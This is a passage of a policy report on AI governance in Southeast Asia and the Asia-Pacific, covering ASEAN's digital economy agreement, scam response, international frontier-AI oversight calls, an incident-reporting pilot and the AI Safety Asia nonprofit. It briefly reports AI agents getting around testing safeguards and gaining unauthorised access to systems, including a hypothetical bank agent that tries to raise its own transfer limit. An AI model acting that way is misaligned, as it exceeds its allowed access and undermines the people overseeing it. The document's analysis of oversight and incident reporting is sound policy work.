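The network has plenty to do. Woo and Yeoh say the region has few people who can do red teaming, build benchmarks, research alignment or model threats. They have an interest in saying so, but Singapore's dominance of the region's joint tests suggests they are right. A public AI safety test in Khmer, Lao and Burmese would be a cheap first project that no company has much reason to pay for. AISA and other groups have their own proposals. Head Topics' *ASEAN adopts online scam principles, DEFA signed* reports that Japan's prime minister announced an AI partnership with ASEAN in November, so Japan may also help.

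### What DEFA changes

DEFA differs because it is legally binding. Negotiations began in September 2023. According to JETRO (2025), Japan's trade promotion agency, the economic ministers announced the "substantial conclusion" of the talks in October 2025, after 14 rounds. Officials finished the work in May 2026, and ministers signed the agreement in Manila on 14 November, as planned, the day before the leaders' summit opened.

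It is due to enter into force 180 days after signing, which would be 13 May 2027. But VietnamPlus' *49th ASEAN Summit highlights action-oriented regional cooperation* (2026) reports that on 18 November Kao was still talking about efforts to promote ratification, so some members may start later than others.

DEFA sets common rules for moving data across borders but leaves governments a lot of discretion. Countries that are ready can open up data flows in particular sectors, and others can join later. The Straits Times' *ASEAN states sign Digital Economy Framework Agreement* (2026) reports that these arrangements would be subject to safeguards for privacy, business confidentiality and national security. The agreement also bans import duties on digital transmissions, according to techUK's *ASEAN concludes the Digital Economy Framework Agreement (DEFA)*. techUK expected the agreement to ban only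 "unnecessary" data localisation, meaning rules that make companies keep data inside a country.

DEFA's effect depends largely on who decides what is necessary. If a Vietnamese insurer wanted to train a fraud-detection model on its customers' records in a Singaporean data centre, Vietnam could join a group of countries that allows such transfers for insurance, or stay out and cite national security. DEFA makes the first option easier but does not clearly rule out the second. Governments therefore keep more control over data, and companies get less certainty, than the term "legally binding" suggests.

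The AI part of DEFA seems even weaker. Allan Gepty, a Philippine trade undersecretary, told reporters in September that AI agreements among ASEAN members usually count as economic and technical cooperation, such as retraining workers. Members would negotiate specific programmes after DEFA takes effect (SunStar, 2026). So DEFA probably requires members to cooperate on AI but sets few rules about what an AI system may do.

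Governments have promoted the agreement mainly as a way to increase growth. Officials say that the region's digital economy will reach about US$1 trillion by 2030 on current trends and could reach US$2 trillion with DEFA. But Singapore's trade ministry cites a report by Google, Temasek and Bain that estimates it at US$368 billion in 2026 and projects that it won't pass US$1 trillion until around 2035. Reaching US$1 trillion by 2030 from that level would take growth of about 28% a year without DEFA. The two forecasts may define the digital economy differently, but the official one looks optimistic.

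Carrying out DEFA will also cost money, especially for members that still need payment and digital identity systems. The Asian Development Bank will pledge up to US$5 billion by 2030 for this, according to The Business Times.

### The Philippine and Singaporean agendas

ASEAN's chair changes every year and strongly influences which projects get attention. As chair in 2026, the Philippines concentrated on getting small businesses to use AI. On 15 November, ASEAN leaders adopted a declaration encouraging affordable tools, training and voluntary checks of firms' readiness to use AI. Asianet Newsable's *ASEAN Leaders Back New AI Declaration to Boost MSME Digital Growth* reports that the declaration also calls for human oversight and accountability through voluntary frameworks.

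The Philippines also proposed an AI hub that would offer small firms advice, training and shared computing. In a statement after its May summit, ASEAN (2026) said the hub would help address the region's "sovereign compute gap".

That gap is very large. The same statement welcomes ASEAN's first shared high-performance computing facility, which has 4.2 petaflops of GPU computing power. That equals about four of Nvidia's H100 chips if the figure refers to the low-precision arithmetic common in AI training, or around 60 if it refers to the high-precision arithmetic used in science. AI Singapore used 32 newer chips just to adapt one model. The facility could be very useful to a university in Vientiane, but it won't make anyone less dependent on American cloud companies.

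Singapore took over on 17 November and will chair ASEAN in 2027. Its theme is "deeper integration, wider partnerships", according to Xinhua's *49th ASEAN Summit concludes in Philippines* (2026). On AI, it plans to continue the Philippine work with small firms and invest in shared language models, governance toolkits and training. It also wants easier data flows and more similar approaches to AI governance across the region, as Baharudin reports. Its economic priorities include starting the first DEFA projects.

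Neither chair has made the risks of frontier AI a main theme for ASEAN. Singapore could still use its year as chair to promote common tests or a shared form for reporting incidents, since it already does this kind of work at home.

ASEAN's chair changes every year, which is a problem for slow projects. Malaysia made AI SAFE a priority as chair in 2025, but by the time the project needed money and staff, the Philippines had taken over with its own priorities. Malaysia still has a reason to finish the project because it will host the secretariat, but it can no longer set the agenda.

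### A deepfake scam on the first day

In the earlier example, a clerk in Manila sends money after a video call with a fake finance director. The callers could be working in a scam centre in Cambodia, and the money could go to a bank account in Kuala Lumpur. The real director finds out two hours later.

At that point the money must be frozen before the gang moves it on. The company calls its bank in Manila, which contacts the bank in Kuala Lumpur, while the Philippine police contact Malaysia's National Scam Response Centre. None of this has to go through ASEAN. In March 2025, for example, police in Singapore and Hong Kong recovered about US$499,000 that a finance director in Singapore had sent after a deepfake video call. Hong Kong isn't in ASEAN, but the two forces' anti-scam centres already worked together.

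ASEAN does have several tools that bear on such a case, most of which its May statement describes:

| Tool | Position in 2026 | Use on the first day |
|---|---|---|
| Regional CERT | Still becoming fully operational in May | Could warn other members about the gang's web addresses and methods, but can't freeze money |
| Anti-scam guide | Voluntary advice, mainly on scams by phone and text message | None, though it might have helped to prevent the scam |
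| Treaty on legal assistance in criminal cases | In force, with new standard forms for requests | Very little, because such requests often take months |
| Extradition treaty | Signed in November 2025, awaiting ratification in May | None |
| Declaration on cybercrime and online scams | Members are running joint activities under it | None directly |
| AI SAFE | No clear sign that it is operating | None |
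| DEFA | Due to take effect in May 2027 | None yet |

On the first day, ASEAN could do little more than circulate a warning. In November it also adopted principles on online scams with the United States, including ten for working with private companies, but these do not give it the power to freeze accounts.

ASEAN could do much more before a scam happens. It could keep a list of officers in each country who can be reached at any hour, and agree on a one-page request that banks and police in every member state recognise. Members could also agree to hold suspicious money for a fixed period, such as 72 hours, while the paperwork follows. None of this requires expertise in AI, because freezing the money works the same way whether the scammer used a deepfake or a human impostor. AI SAFE would be useful later if it passed recordings of the call to banks so that they could test their own checks.

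Catching the gang is harder because it depends on Cambodia. ASEAN decides by consensus, so the governments of countries with large scam industries have as much power over a regional agreement as the victims' governments. The members with the main banking centres could start a system for freezing funds quickly without waiting for the others, just as DEFA lets willing countries go first.

### Whether consensus and voluntary guides suit the region

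Defenders of ASEAN's approach point out that its members have little in common. Singapore tests AI agents while Timor-Leste is still finishing its cybercrime law, so a single binding rule would be either too weak for Singapore or impossible for Timor-Leste to implement. A voluntary guide avoids this problem and gives officials in poorer countries something to copy. It is also fairly quick to produce. The 2024 guide took about a year, whereas DEFA will have taken more than three and a half years from the start of negotiations to its planned entry into force, by which time the models an AI rule was written for would be out of use.

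Critics reply that the result is a pile of documents. Kao himself said that leaders adopted or noted 117 documents at the November 2026 summit and related meetings, and now had to turn commitments into measurable action. *A Trump-Xi AI hotline is not governance. ASEAN must build its own* (Phar and Li, *The Jakarta Post*, 2026) argues that a crisis hotline between Washington and Beijing won't protect Southeast Asia from the side effects of frontier AI. That is probably right, but a regional system that can only give advice wouldn't offer much protection either.

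ASEAN's eleven governments signed a binding agreement on digital trade under the same consensus rule, so their diversity explains the lack of binding AI rules less than defenders of the voluntary approach suggest. They could have done something similar for a few simple AI duties, such as telling each other about serious incidents, and given poorer members more time to comply. They chose not to, presumably because they expect to make money from digital trade, while AI safety would mostly mean more work for them.

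Binding agreements can also be ineffective in ASEAN. The extradition treaty had no practical effect while it was awaiting ratification. ASEAN has had a formal procedure for settling economic disputes since 2004, but its members have apparently never used it. A binding AI agreement might therefore have no more effect than a non-binding guide, at least on members that didn't want to follow it.

Voluntary guides seem right for technical advice, and Brunei's experience is modest evidence that they help small administrations. They work poorly for urgent problems and for governments that would rather not cooperate. For scams and serious AI incidents, a small group of willing members that can reach one another by phone would be more useful than another declaration by all eleven.

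ASEAN could also find out whether its guides work if each member published a page a year on how it had used them. This would cost almost nothing and require no enforcement. But governments with little to report might not like the comparison, and any one of them could block the idea.

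## Asia-Pacific governments in global AI negotiations

No ASEAN member trains frontier models, so even a much more effective ASEAN would depend on decisions made in California and Hangzhou. Governments across the wider region have tried to influence those decisions in four ways. India campaigns for access, and China builds its own institutions. Singapore and Australia have joined a coalition that wants international oversight of frontier AI, while Japan and South Korea work mostly through allies and small groups.

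Most of these governments took the same position in 2024. At the Seoul summit that May, eight of them signed a ministerial statement with the United States, the European Union and others. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, the signatories agreed that frontier AI could pose "severe risks" by helping non-state groups to make or use chemical or biological weapons. Two later initiatives attracted far fewer of them:

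| Government | Seoul statement, May 2024 | September 2026 call, at launch | Leader at the Paris meeting, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | Yes | Yes | No |
| Singapore | Yes | Yes | No |
| Japan | Yes | No | Yes |
| South Korea | Yes | No | No |
| India | Yes | No | No |
| Indonesia | Yes | No | No |
| New Zealand | Yes | No | No |
| Philippines | Yes | No | No |
| China | No | No | No |

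The United States' absence from the September call is a more likely explanation than six governments changing their minds about biological weapons. The call also raised the possibility of an international institution to check on frontier AI.

### India's campaign for access

India hosted the fourth global AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026. More than 80 countries endorsed the summit's declaration, including China and the United States. The United States had refused to sign the declaration from the Paris summit a year earlier.

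The declaration was easy to endorse because it is voluntary and mostly about spreading the benefits of AI, through cheaper access to computing power and data, training for workers, and AI for science. The results included the Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of safety tools, tests and good practice, and a charter on widening access to basic AI resources. Several AI developers also voluntarily committed in Delhi to publish aggregated data on how people use AI and to test their models in more languages. AISA and other civil-society groups held sessions at the summit.

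The language commitment could matter a great deal to a farmer who asks a chatbot for advice in Odia. But the declaration sets no penalty for a developer that tests its models badly in Odia or doesn't test them at all.

In September 2026, India's external affairs minister, S. Jaishankar, warned against letting AI create new divides and urged developing countries to use their existing platforms so that "our concerns do not get deprioritised", according to Outlook India. He also proposed that they share AI tools and frameworks developed at home.

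Concern about inclusion doesn't fully explain why India was missing from the September call, because the signatories also promised not to widen the gap between countries. India may prefer to lead a group of its own. It may also dislike the nuclear comparison that one of the call's organisers made. India has never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which it considers unfair because the treaty let the countries that already had nuclear weapons keep them. An AI institution that restricted newcomers more than established developers would raise the same objection. (This is a guess about India's motives, not its stated position.)

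### China's institutions

Since 2023, China has published a Global AI Governance Initiative, two versions of its safety framework and, in July 2025, a Global AI Governance Action Plan. The action plan combines development aid for poorer countries, including computing infrastructure and training, with safety measures such as risk testing, sharing information about threats, and emergency response.

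*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2025), a report for the World Internet Conference, argues for a system centred on the United Nations because AI risks cross borders and no country can contain them alone. It also criticises export controls as zero-sum thinking that makes countries less willing to cooperate on safety. The concern about trust is fair, though the criticism also serves China's interests, since China is the main target of the controls.

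The World AI Cooperation Organization has gone further than the other proposals. It was only a proposal in November 2025, but 29 countries had signed its founding agreement by July 2026. It has yet to show that it can do useful work. A good early sign would be if it published a safety test that a Chinese developer had failed.

For a founding member such as Laos, membership costs little and could bring training and computing power that the United States hasn't offered on similar terms. But officials trained on Chinese systems may find it harder to switch suppliers later. China calls for UN-centred governance while building an organisation in Shanghai. The two are compatible if the new body does practical work and leaves rule-making to the UN, but US officials are unlikely to believe it will.

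### A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched the September call on the 21st, during the UN General Assembly in New York. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives the full text. It cites recent cases in which AI systems got around testing safeguards and broke into real computer systems, and it makes three requests:

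- **Companies** should develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation by qualified people with enough access to judge the risks.
- **Governments and regional organisations** should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that every region has access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
- **UN members** should build on existing bodies and explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when models cross certain capability thresholds.

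The signatories didn't ask for a slowdown. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out that their call is not binding, creates no agency and defines no thresholds. The call also leaves open who would make the testing mandatory. Singapore has no law requiring it, and Australia's planned law would cover only models trained in Australia.

A threshold could be a model's ability to break into a well-defended company network without human help. Testing for that ability before release would require the developer's cooperation or a law in the developer's home country. South Korea's AI Basic Act counts the computing used in training, which is easier to measure but is a weaker indicator of what a model can do.

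Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026) reports that Støre compared the possible institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency. Its inspectors count nuclear material and visit the sites that hold it, under agreements with governments. AI is harder to inspect because anyone can copy a model in minutes. Large data centres are easier to find, so a verification system would probably start with them. But most of the important ones are in the United States and China, which haven't signed.

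cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* reports a different objection from Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a digital-rights group in Berlin. He says that a global agreement will take years, while Europe and the United States could already use existing laws against the companies responsible. This seems right about Washington and Brussels. It helps Singapore much less, because Singapore can't prosecute a Californian executive for a decision made in California.

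### Who signed

Press accounts differ on how many countries signed. The launch list has 22 names but only 20 countries, because Finland's president and prime minister both signed and one name is the president of the European Commission. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, reports 21 countries, and AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026) reports 22.

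Australia and Singapore were the only countries covered here on the launch list. The Queenslander's *Australia joins global calls to rein in AI expansion* (2026) reports that Anthony Albanese signed for Australia, and Lawrence Wong signed for Singapore. China, Japan, India, South Korea, New Zealand and the other ten ASEAN members were absent from it. The Independent Singapore's *Singapore Prime Minister Lawrence Wong* reports that nine more countries signed soon afterwards but doesn't name them, so some of the absent governments may have joined since.

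A government can attend later meetings without signing, so attendance doesn't show who signed. AsiaOne counts 22 countries at the follow-up meeting on 28 October, while Calea Europeană's *Dan Neculăescu* (2026), citing the Norwegian government's website, reports that leaders from 31 took part.

Wong said he signed because the risks cross borders, so safeguards need international cooperation. Three days after the launch, Tan Kiat How, a senior minister of state in Singapore, said that countries don't all have to regulate AI in the same way. *Countries can find common ground on AI safeguards, incident reporting* (Lee, 2026) reports that Tan wanted common ground on credible tests, when a dangerous ability calls for extra safeguards, shared incident reports and open lines of communication. Later that week, Singapore raised the idea of a UN framework convention on AI safeguards. In this kind of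 treaty, states usually agree on general duties first and negotiate detailed rules later, as they did on climate change.

### The incident-reporting pilot

At the meeting on 28 October, Wong proposed an international pilot for reporting AI incidents. He pointed out that most knowledge about the safety of frontier models comes from their developers, although governments and businesses that use the models also see them fail. In one Australian case, according to Lee's article, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to the government's Medicare statistics portal.

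The pilot would work in four steps:

1. Interested countries agree on categories of incident and on what information to share about each.
2. They work out how to collect reports and exchange them securely.
3. They run the system for a time to see what works and what goes wrong.
4. If they trust the results, they consider a wider framework.

Wong wants to include near misses, meaning serious failures that could have caused harm but didn't. Existing reporting rules often leave these out. He also suggested that small groups of countries from different regions lead the practical work and build on existing schemes. His proposal didn't list members or give a start date.

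The model is aviation, where international rules require investigators to study a crash in order to prevent the next one and leave blame to the courts. Near misses are reported separately. In the United States, pilots and mechanics can report their own mistakes confidentially to NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines and removes names before sharing the lessons. People report because someone who discloses an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty.

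Suppose a bank in Jakarta uses an AI agent to match payments with invoices. The agent finds an administrator's password in a shared folder and tries to raise its own transfer limit, but a second log-in check stops it. No money moves. A report on this near miss might look like this:

| Part of the report | Possible entry | Who might want to leave it out |
|---|---|---|
| Category | Attempted unauthorised access, no harm | A government that wants to look safe to investors |
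| System | Model, version and surrounding software | The developer, to protect sales |
| Task and access | Matching payments, with access to shared files | The bank, because it left a password there |
| Events | Steps from the agent's logs, without customer data | Both companies, if they fear a lawsuit |
| Safeguards | Which checks failed and which one worked | Both companies, until they fix the flaw |
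| Advice | Keep passwords out of files that agents can read | Probably nobody |

Governments have further reasons to keep quiet. An intelligence agency may have been using the model, or may want to exploit the same flaw against others. A ministry that depends on a developer for early access to new models may not want to embarrass that developer.

Sharing reports is worthwhile for small countries because rare failures are hard to spot alone. Suppose an agent behaves dangerously once in 10,000 tasks. A country that runs 2,000 tasks has an 18% chance of seeing the failure. Ten such countries that pool their reports have an 86% chance. This assumes that someone notices and reports the failure, but AI failures can be much less visible than a plane crash.

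Common categories would also improve the statistics. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh cite a rise in recorded AI incidents from about 400 in 2019 to more than 7,900 in 2024. The figures come from a monitor that the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, compiles from news reports, so some of the rise reflects greater news coverage of AI. In a voluntary pilot, a country that reports its incidents more honestly than others could easily look more dangerous than it is.

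Wong's idea has competitors. According to the UK government, the network of safety institutes that leaders agreed on in Seoul in 2024 was already meant to monitor "AI harms and safety incidents". *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026) reports that about 400 scientists asked on 13 October for an international body that would keep a registry of significant security incidents and eventually make it public. They also want strict standards for containing dangerous models during tests, because they don't trust voluntary commitments. Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher who didn't sign, regards the recent incidents as engineering failures. That view is compatible with incident reporting, since engineers learn from failures.

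A public registry would put more pressure on developers, but a confidential exchange would probably collect more near misses. The pilot could combine the two by exchanging full reports privately and publishing anonymized lessons after a fixed period, such as 90 days.

### Japan and South Korea in smaller groups

Japan and South Korea prefer groups whose members share allies or technical interests. In 2023, Japan led the G7's Hiroshima AI Process, which produced a voluntary code of conduct for advanced AI developers. Companies can now report through the OECD on how they follow it. South Korea hosted the 2024 AI Seoul Summit, where 16 companies, including Samsung and Naver, made voluntary safety commitments. Both countries belong to the international network of AI safety institutes and to the American-led Pax Silica.

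Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, took part in the meeting that produced the Paris Call on 9 November 2026. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) lists eight visiting national leaders or governments, the US treasury secretary and seven companies. The participants promised a common framework for evaluating models, based partly on the safety institutes' work. The framework would cover cyberattacks, biological, chemical and nuclear risks, and loss of control. They also agreed to put non-sensitive test results in a public repository and to strengthen early warning and incident reporting. Developers promised to give independent experts access to their models and to build ways to shut the models down.

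The Paris Call overlaps heavily with the September call, so differences over safety policy probably don't explain Japan's choice. An American cabinet member attended the Paris meeting. Its plans for new institutions were also vaguer, since the participants agreed only to study a specific mechanism for cooperation. Takaichi supported more technical exchange through Japan's safety institute and said that states could take different approaches to monitoring models, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). The French announcement contained no timetable or penalties.

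The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) opens by promising AI that is "widely available to all", which is close to what India wants. But a promise of access from companies and rich countries doesn't give Cambodia a say in which languages they test AI in.

Small groups can work faster than the UN because their members have similar skills and trust one another more. Members also get to know the officials who control access to restricted models. Even so, a close alliance with the United States doesn't guarantee access, and Japan and South Korea could lose it as Britain did. The Trump administration blocked American laboratories from giving Britain's AI Security Institute early access to their models, and lifted the block only on 11 October.

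### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China, the two countries with the most influence over frontier AI, hold their own talks. Senior officials from both countries met on 20 September, four days before Donald Trump and Xi Jinping were due to meet, and promised more discussions on AI safety, The Straits Times reported. The most concrete result appears to be a plan for an AI hotline between the two governments. The plan is much less ambitious than the institution proposed in the September call, and there is no sign that the two leaders agreed to limit what their companies build.

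In his speech to the UN on 22 September, Trump said the United States would reject any globalist plan to control AI, according to Reporter.gr's *Το «Group Chat» των ισχυρών του κόσμου για να μπουν κανόνες*. The next day his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, argued against new global governance structures. Within the United States, the administration relies on a September accord in which six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Nvidia, accepted voluntary safety measures with no formal means of enforcement.

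A hotline between Washington and Beijing could still prevent a disaster. If an AI agent that nobody controlled attacked a Chinese power grid from American servers, a quick call might stop Beijing from treating it as an American attack. Taiwan, Japan and the Philippines would benefit at least as much as the United States and China, because they would be close to the fighting in a war between the two.

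Phar and Li are right that this leaves Southeast Asia exposed to other dangers. If the same agent shut down a port in Vietnam, neither superpower would have to tell Hanoi what it knew. They might prefer to say nothing, especially if the fault lay in a model that one of them was using for espionage. A bilateral deal could also leave third countries worse off. Washington and Beijing might agree to keep their most capable models from spreading, which could make the world safer but would deny every other government access to them.

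Other governments could reduce these risks without joining the hotline by asking both powers to promise to warn any country whose systems an AI incident has reached. A shared list of contacts, which the pilot could provide, would be enough to deliver the warning.

### How much leverage middle powers have

Tran offers the most developed argument that middle powers can influence AI governance. Outsiders can't fully see how advanced models work, and neither the United States nor China will readily believe the other's claims about its systems. A third party trusted by both could test models, certify them and translate between different sets of rules. Tran calls South Korea, Singapore and India "technological swing states" that delay commitments, align with different powers on different issues, and act as intermediaries on standards.

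Singapore best fits the role of intermediary between the United States and China. It has persuaded researchers and companies from both countries to discuss the same safety research. But it can mediate only if both sides want it to. China might accept a Singaporean test of an American model, for example, while the United States might see no reason to allow one.

The region's governments also have harder forms of leverage:

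| Government | What it holds | What makes it hard to use |
|---|---|---|
| India | A market of more than 1.4 billion people | Its businesses rely on foreign models |
| Taiwan | Most of the world's advanced chip production | It relies on American military support and has no UN vote |
| South Korea | Most of the world's production of the fast memory used in AI chips | Its companies need American customers and chip designs |
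| Japan | Chipmaking materials and machines | It rarely breaks with Washington on security |
| Malaysia | Data centres, electricity and chip packaging | Investors can expand elsewhere |
| Australia | Minerals, land and a close alliance | It wants to attract data centres |
| ASEAN members | 11 UN votes | They seldom agree on security |
| Pacific island states | 12 UN votes | They depend on aid, often from rival powers |

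The supply-chain positions look strongest but are also the hardest to use. If South Korea withheld memory chips until American companies accepted outside testing, it would damage its own biggest exporters and probably provoke retaliation. It would also have to coordinate with other customers of the American company Micron, because they would otherwise order more from Micron. The threat is more believable as a defence, such as when another country tries to cut South Korea off.

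Votes in the UN General Assembly are easy to use but don't achieve much alone. The countries covered here have 29 of the 193, including China's. The Assembly can create institutions, as it did in 2025 when it set up a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on AI governance. The panel has since described the possible loss of human control as a matter of collective security. But the Assembly can't make a company give access to its laboratory. The Security Council can impose binding duties on states, but the United States and China each have a veto there. They also provide about two-fifths of the UN's regular budget, so a new agency that they opposed would start short of both money and access.

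Market access seems the most useful form of leverage, because it works on companies directly. A company has a financial reason to accept a safety rule if:

p × L > C

A developer has a financial reason to comply with a rule when its expected loss from being blocked exceeds the cost of complying. A hypothetical developer earns US$50 million a year in one country, sees a 10% chance of a ban and would have to spend US$20 million on compliance. Its expected loss is only US$5 million, so it ignores the rule. If five such countries adopted the same rule and would block the developer together, its expected loss would be US$25 million and it would comply. This is why small markets need a common rule. Shared rules also lower the cost of complying, because a company can meet them all with one set of tests.

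The Grok bans may have worked partly in this way. A demand to delay a frontier model would be much harder to enforce, since a company might accept losing the Indonesian and Malaysian markets for a year to stay ahead of its rivals. Governments would also hesitate to give up a model their own businesses wanted.

The sceptics Reporter.gr describes are mostly right that a global standards body would have limited influence without American and Chinese support. Many of the countries asking for one are customers for frontier AI, so they can't order a laboratory to stop. They can still ask for incident reports, tests in their own languages and a warning when something goes wrong, all of which would burden a developer far less than a delay. Malaysia could also let international inspectors practise on real data centres, including some with Chinese customers. But if it did so alone, investors could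 move their next project to Thailand.

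## AI Safety Asia and other organisations devoted to AI safety

Even a government that can't order a laboratory to stop has votes, a market and embassies, all of which a nonprofit lacks. A nonprofit can bring officials together, publish research, train people or test models, but it depends on others to act on the results. AI Safety Asia (AISA) does the first three. FAR.AI, an American research group with an office in Singapore, concentrates on testing. Concordia AI works in Beijing, where the state leaves little room for pressure groups. All three pay more attention to catastrophic risk than most of the region's governments do, so they can be accused of importing concerns from outside the region.

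### The people behind AISA

AISA's founders in 2024 included Edward Tsoi and Lyantoniette Chua. Tsoi, the chief executive, used to run a startup's Asia-Pacific business. He also founded a Hong Kong charity that has supported education in Myanmar since 2011 and served on the board of Amnesty International Hong Kong, according to the World Economic Forum's *Tsoi Mang Hin*. Chua founded The Ambit, the unfunded Philippine initiative on responsible AI. The Org's *Lyantoniette Chua* also lists her as a course facilitator at the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit best known for warning that AI could cause human extinction.

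According to Brookings' *AI safety governance in Southeast Asia* (2025), Supheakmungkol Sarin, who previously worked at Google, was AISA's executive director when it launched its joint study with Brookings. Alejandro Reyes, an academic in Hong Kong, is chief strategy officer. The organisation is small. The 2025 study credits eight people then at AISA, some of whom may have been part-time. Where it is based is unclear. Civic Tech Field Guide's *AI Safety Asia (AISA)* lists it in Manila, but AISA's press release on the Delhi summit came from Hong Kong.

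AISA's funders are even harder to identify. AISA named no existing funder in its appeal for the Delhi project or in that press release. It published the appeal on Manifund, a website where donors choose charitable projects to support. Many of the site's users belong to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good per dollar and has long funded work on extinction risks. The choice of site suggests what kind of donor AISA hoped to reach, but it doesn't show who gave.

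AISA says it has "engaged" more than 2,000 AI governance professionals in 16 Asian countries. That could include anyone from a fellow who finished a course to a person who watched one webinar. The audiences for the six roundtables behind the 2025 study could account for about half of the total.

### Training, research and convening

AISA tries to change policy by training officials. Its pilot fellowship, AISA Scholars, lasts 12 weeks and takes early-career researchers and officials, according to Civic Tech Field Guide's *AISA Governance Academy* (2025). The programme was to start with the Philippines and Indonesia. Fellows learn policy research and risk management, and meet people doing similar work in other countries.

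Suppose an official from Jakarta learns on the course that a chatbot's safeguards can fail in Javanese. A year later, her ministry wants to buy a chatbot, and she gets a Javanese test written into the tender. This doesn't require a new law, but her boss has to listen and she has to still be in the job, which is far from certain when technology companies pay more. The academy also wants to reach middle-ranking and senior civil servants, who have more power to change a tender but would find it harder to spare 12 weeks.

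The research includes an online database, the Southeast Asia AI Policy Observatory, which SEA AI Observatory's *Mapping AI Policies Across Southeast Asia* describes as a central hub for tracking and comparing AI policies. A Philippine official could use it to see how Vietnam classifies risky systems before drafting a similar rule, or to show a minister that neighbouring countries are ahead. This would save a small ministry a lot of searching. But wrong or outdated entries would spread mistakes quickly, and AI laws now change so often that keeping the database current would take several people.

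Chua and colleagues recommend that ASEAN governments use the Observatory as a common reference point. Chua advises the Observatory, and her co-author Philip Tham contributed to its software, so they are recommending their own tool. It may still be the best one available, but ASEAN would want to know who will pay for updates before relying on it.

A third project, RAISE SEA, is part research and part convening. It uses AI to help build scenarios such as an AI arms race, mass automation or an accident caused by a system with the wrong goals. Leaders then work through these in workshops and write "Preparedness Playbooks". Paris Peace Forum's *RAISE SEA* (2025) presents the project's purpose as reducing catastrophic risks to peace. Exercises like this can show a minister that nobody knows who would switch a system off, but they can also persuade people that a scenario is likely just because they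 have spent time imagining it.

The convening work depends on the same people meeting repeatedly. Lee Wan Sie, who heads AI governance and safety at Singapore's IMDA, spoke at AISA's roundtable in November 2024, at the launch of the study in August 2025 and in Delhi in February 2026. Repeated meetings are probably how officials come to trust each other, but they also leave a fairly small group speaking for a very large region.

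### The recommendations to ASEAN and its members

The 2025 study ends with ten recommendations, four for ASEAN over 2025–2028 and six for national governments over 2025–2030. Few officials would dispute some of them, such as carrying out policies already announced, but others would require ASEAN to do something new.

The most ambitious is a Southeast Asia Frontier AI and Emergency Risk Special Taskforce, or SAFER. It would do five things:

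- identify frontier and catastrophic risks that directly affect the region's governments;
- run planning exercises based on them;
- monitor AI agents and progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most mental tasks;
- help members agree on positions for global negotiations;
- assemble a corps of technical experts to represent the region where international standards get written.

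Chua and colleagues worry that the taskforce could become another slow committee. They suggest a narrow mandate and a clause that would close the taskforce, or merge it into ASEAN's existing working group, unless members renewed it by consensus. Because renewal would require consensus, a single government could end the taskforce, perhaps when its warnings became inconvenient.

The money could come from existing Japanese and European funds for ASEAN, which would spare poorer members the expense. But a body meant to give Southeast Asia its own voice on frontier AI would then depend on outsiders from the start. ASEAN does not appear to have set up the taskforce. ASEAN AI SAFE still shows little sign of activity, so giving SAFER's tasks to that network would make more sense than creating a second body.

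Another recommendation is to make national rules compatible instead of adopting a single regional law. ASEAN would write a playbook showing which of each country's requirements are equivalent to its neighbours'. If a Thai company had already tested a hospital triage tool in Singapore, a Vietnamese assessor could accept the parts of the test that Vietnamese law also requires and check only how well the tool handles Vietnamese. The playbook would be modelled on American "crosswalks", documents that match one AI risk framework with another. This work is dull but probably worth more than most declarations, because without it a small company could pay for nearly the same test several times.

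Chua and colleagues also want all members to reach a common minimum. They suggest a national AI strategy, voluntary rules covering the whole life of an AI system, and some policy on frontier AI, possibly with red lines for AGI. The weakness of this minimum is that a country such as Laos could meet it with documents alone, without employing anyone who can test a model.

A proposal for members to share data looks better, since a small country sees few AI incidents on its own. Members would pool accident logs from self-driving cars, misdiagnoses by medical AI, and examples of prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a text to make a model misbehave. But hospitals and carmakers would have to agree to hand over embarrassing records, and the study does not explain why they would.

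Fourth, Chua and colleagues recommend cooperation agreements with the rival groups of safety institutes, namely the international network of institutes, India's institute and the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a consortium of existing Chinese institutions. These bodies had little contact with one another in 2025, and ASEAN could have served as a link. Singapore was already doing part of this job alone, having held the first of its research meetings on the Singapore Consensus four months before the study came out.

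Chua and colleagues rank their priorities by urgency and importance, and they rate preparing for frontier AI high on both. They rate strategies for catastrophic risk as important but only moderately urgent, a notable concession for a group with AISA's interests. They give two reasons: many members still lack basic laws, and the rest of the world hasn't settled how to manage such risks either.

An opinion article by Chua and two colleagues, excerpted in the study, proposed a plan for three successive ASEAN chairs. Malaysia would create a safety network in 2025, the Philippines would train people across generations in 2026, and Singapore would finish with a regional declaration and roadmap on AI governance in 2027. Malaysia did create the network, but ASEAN's digital ministers had endorsed that project seven months before the study came out. The Philippines chose small businesses as its theme.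 Singapore's plans for toolkits and more closely aligned rules are close to the third step, although Singapore would probably have made these plans without AISA's suggestion.

### The crisis diplomacy session in Delhi

AISA's most fully documented attempt to get governments to act is a session it held at the India AI Impact Summit. In its appeal, AI Safety Asia asked for US$60,000: $30,000 for staff and contractors, $27,500 for activities and $2,500 for overheads. It planned to use the presence of senior officials in Delhi to start practical cooperation on AI crises, and it set out the sequence in unusual detail:

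1. Hold a 55-minute session at ministerial level, with an opening speech by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley.
2. Ask the officials present to register their interest before they leave.
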